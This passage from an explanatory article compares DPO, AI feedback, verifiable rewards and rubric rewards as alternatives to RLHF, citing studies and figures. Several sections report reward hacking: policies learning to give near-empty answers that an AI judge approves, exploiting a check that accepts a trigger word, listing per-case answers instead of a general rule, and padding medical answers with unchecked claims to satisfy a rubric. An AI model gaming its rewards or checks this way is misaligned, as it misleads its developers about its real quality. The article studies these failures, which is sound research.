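Suppose β is 0.1. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 53%. For that chance to reach 73%, the odds of A over B have to grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. RLHF with the same β and a reward gap of 1 would end at the same odds. The two methods give exactly the same result if the policy can give any answer any probability and there are enough comparisons.

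DPO takes less computing than RLHF but needs the same comparisons, each of which still provides at most one bit of information. It also avoids the noise that comes from sampling answers and scoring them at the end, but one label still applies to the whole answer. If the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B open with the same words, the updates to those words cancel. From the point where the answers diverge, training pushes up the probability of every token in A and pushes down the probability of every token in B, including B's lively prose.

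### How an implicit reward goes wrong

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B change relative to each other, so it can fall even when A becomes less likely. If A becomes ten times less probable and B a thousand times less, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that win rates rose at first as the chosen answers became less probable, and fell only later. With a weak KL penalty, though, most policies peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate, so a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop training.

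Implicit rewards also make more errors on some unfamiliar answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. The two were about equally accurate on data similar to those comparisons, but on unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

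Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed, using four handwritten answers of each kind. When they paraphrased the answers, a separate reward model still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward nearly reversed the intended preference on the new wordings. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, and making one wording more probable can make another wording of the same idea less probable.

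That experiment used very few answers and probably exaggerates the problem. With a full chat dataset, separate reward models still did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write good ones. They trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route 99% of the time, but the model never produced one.

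DPO can fail even with unlimited, accurate comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy initially chooses each a third of the time. It has one adjustable number, which makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable, or the reverse. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO fits them by making the first answer more probable, which makes the second, the best answer, less probable. At β = 1, the best answer's probability drops from 33% to 9% and the average true reward from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would raise that probability to 66% and the average reward to 2.42.

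A language model has billions of adjustable numbers but still can't set the probability of every possible answer separately. The example also depends on a very uneven dataset. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO would move in the right direction. The example therefore shows that the choice of pairs can matter more for DPO than for RLHF, not that DPO usually makes policies worse. To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the loss, and their version consistently beat plain DPO in tests on language models.

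Developers can also repeat DPO on new answers, with a reward model choosing the better answer in each pair. They can use a separate reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary, or the implicit one that DPO training produces. When Lin and colleagues did this for two rounds, a small Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

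### AI feedback

AI feedback keeps the comparisons but has a language model make them instead of people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 a prompt and two answers, and used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the label. A label of 90% therefore records a stronger preference than one of 60%. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the model's choice depended partly on which answer came first.

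The researchers estimated that an AI comparison cost 6 cents, less than a tenth of their price for a human one. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts an AI comparison at under 1 cent and a human one at about $1 to more than $10.

Human evaluators liked the policies trained on AI feedback and on human feedback about equally. They preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the supervised model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. The AI judge was much larger than the policy, but when the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time.

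Newer models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, at least on narrow questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could judge whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. The models' F1 scores against human graders were 79% to 81%. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both wrong approvals and missed ones.

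The remaining errors matter more than their number suggests, because AI judges tend to make the same ones. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

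AI feedback makes it easier to keep the reward up to date, because the judge can label the policy's latest answers without waiting for a vendor's weekly batch. The PaLM 2 researchers also tried removing the reward model and having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. But the policy then trains directly on the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies learned to produce empty or nearly empty answers because an AI judge approved them.

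### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can split the labelling between people and AI. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes one way to do this. The team collected labels from people and GPT-4 on more than 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels, then fitted a formula to predict each model's RewardBench score from features of the pairs that had human labels in the mixture, such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers. The team could then compare many possible mixtures without training a reward model on each.

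The best mixture used about 37% of the human labels and gave a higher score than the full human set. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 100,000 comparisons in these proportions would cost about $29,000 instead of $67,000, not counting the labels needed to fit the formula.

RewardBench tests the reward model, not the policy, and the team chose the mixture for its predicted score on that test. The result shows that GPT-4's labels suited the benchmark better on many pairs, but they may not have been closer to what people want. Similar results on three other datasets make it less likely that the gain was specific to one dataset.

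Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model. This fits the evidence that crowd workers miss errors in difficult material. The PaLM 2 researchers had found no benefit from combining human and AI feedback, so choosing which pairs people label probably matters more than simply mixing the two sources. Xu and colleagues sent people mainly the labels that an AI had probably got wrong, and policies trained on the corrected data outperformed those trained on human labels alone.

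### Verifiable rewards

With verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the policy's code against tests, and usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Someone still has to supply the problems, answers and tests, but the program can then score any number of attempts at each problem. If the check is correct and complete, this removes the errors of a learned reward model. But the reward still usually comes only at the end of an attempt, which Hübotter and colleagues call a "severe credit-assignment bottleneck".

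Checks also make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, checks of mathematical answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. Tests of code more often accept programs that are wrong. If a check accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the average reward for a right answer is higher than for a wrong one by

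1 − a − b

When both error rates are 40%, the difference is only 0.2, but it still favours right answers. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model's score on MATH500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do much more damage than random errors. In a controlled test on arithmetic, researchers made the check accept any answer that contained a certain word. The policy trained with this check got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct check. Overrated answers in RLHF do damage in the same way. A check that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can therefore be worse for training than one that makes many random mistakes.

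A check can work as written and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as one that tells eastbound trains from westbound ones by their cars. The check tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and OLMo 3, often listed each train's direction instead of giving a rule. Models without such training, including GPT-4.5, didn't do this. A list can't sort a new train, so a check that used new examples would catch the shortcut.

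### Rubrics

Many tasks have no correct answer to check but do have qualities that people can name. A rubric is a list of such criteria for a prompt, each with a weight. A language model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case an answer earns the criterion's weight by avoiding the fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

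For the story about the bear, a rubric might give a weight of 1 for reaching the beach, 1 for befriending the seal and 2 for returning home. If both answers include the seal, A scores 1 and B, which leaves the bear at the beach, scores 0.5. The rubric shows why B scores lower. But it has no criterion for lively prose, so B gets no credit for that, and a dull story that includes all three events gets full marks.

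A judge that marks an answer on ten yes-or-no criteria can record up to 10 bits about it. Adding the marks with equal weights leaves only 11 possible totals, or at most 3.5 bits, so the policy usually receives much less information than the judge recorded. It also receives the total only after the answer is complete.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations used to test models, but language models write many other rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and write criteria that would explain the choice. They then removed rubrics that didn't lead to the same choice. This turns a comparison into stated reasons, but the reasons are the model's guesses. In the earlier example of a labeller who rejects a joke, a rule against all humour and a rule against jokes about professions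 would both pass this filter.

Rubrics seem to work well alongside other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. The survey also covers mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

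### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways rubric training can fail. The judge can apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria can be incomplete. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At intervals, they measured how often all three leading models mentioned earlier rejected the credit given for criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn it.

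The rate of rejected credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as approving an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

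A better judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws, though. The three leading models compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

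The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or being correct. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

AI models made all these judgements, and the evidence about the cause is correlational. But the same models changed their preference when they stopped using the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric omitted something that otherwise affected their judgements. Having better authors write the rubrics would probably help only partly, since even the rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench put 76% of their weight on whether something is present. A rising HealthBench score is therefore also weak evidence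 that answers have improved overall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to score well with a fixed template. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. But if the criteria have equal weights and a fixed number are left out, an answer's average score over many steps equals its score on the full rubric. The method may slow or disrupt gaming of the rubric, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

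### What developers combine

Published recipes combine these methods. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares versions of Ai2's OLMo 3, already trained with DPO, before and after training with verifiable rewards. The paper also explains why checks alone may not be enough. A program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs but not that it does what the user asked, so some developers add a preference reward model or an AI judge. The added model requires more memory and computing and brings back the errors of a learned judge.

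Each of these methods still uses human judgement, but often at a different point. People may label the pairs on which an AI judge is unreliable, or write the criteria and tests that a program applies. They also check the judges, as the graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. The table shows how each alternative affects the four limits of RLHF.

| Alternative | Cost of human judgements | Information in each judgement | Late reward | Errors on unfamiliar inputs |
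|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF | No sampling noise, but one verdict per answer | Remain, and can be worse for new wordings |
| AI feedback | Mostly removed | Can include strength and reasons | Remains | Fresh labels help, but the AI judge adds its own errors |
| Verifiable rewards | Moves to writing problems and checks | At most one bit for pass or fail | Usually remains | Removed where the check is correct and complete |
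| Rubrics | Moves to writing criteria | Reasons are explicit, but the total hides them | Usually remains | Move to the judge and to missing criteria |
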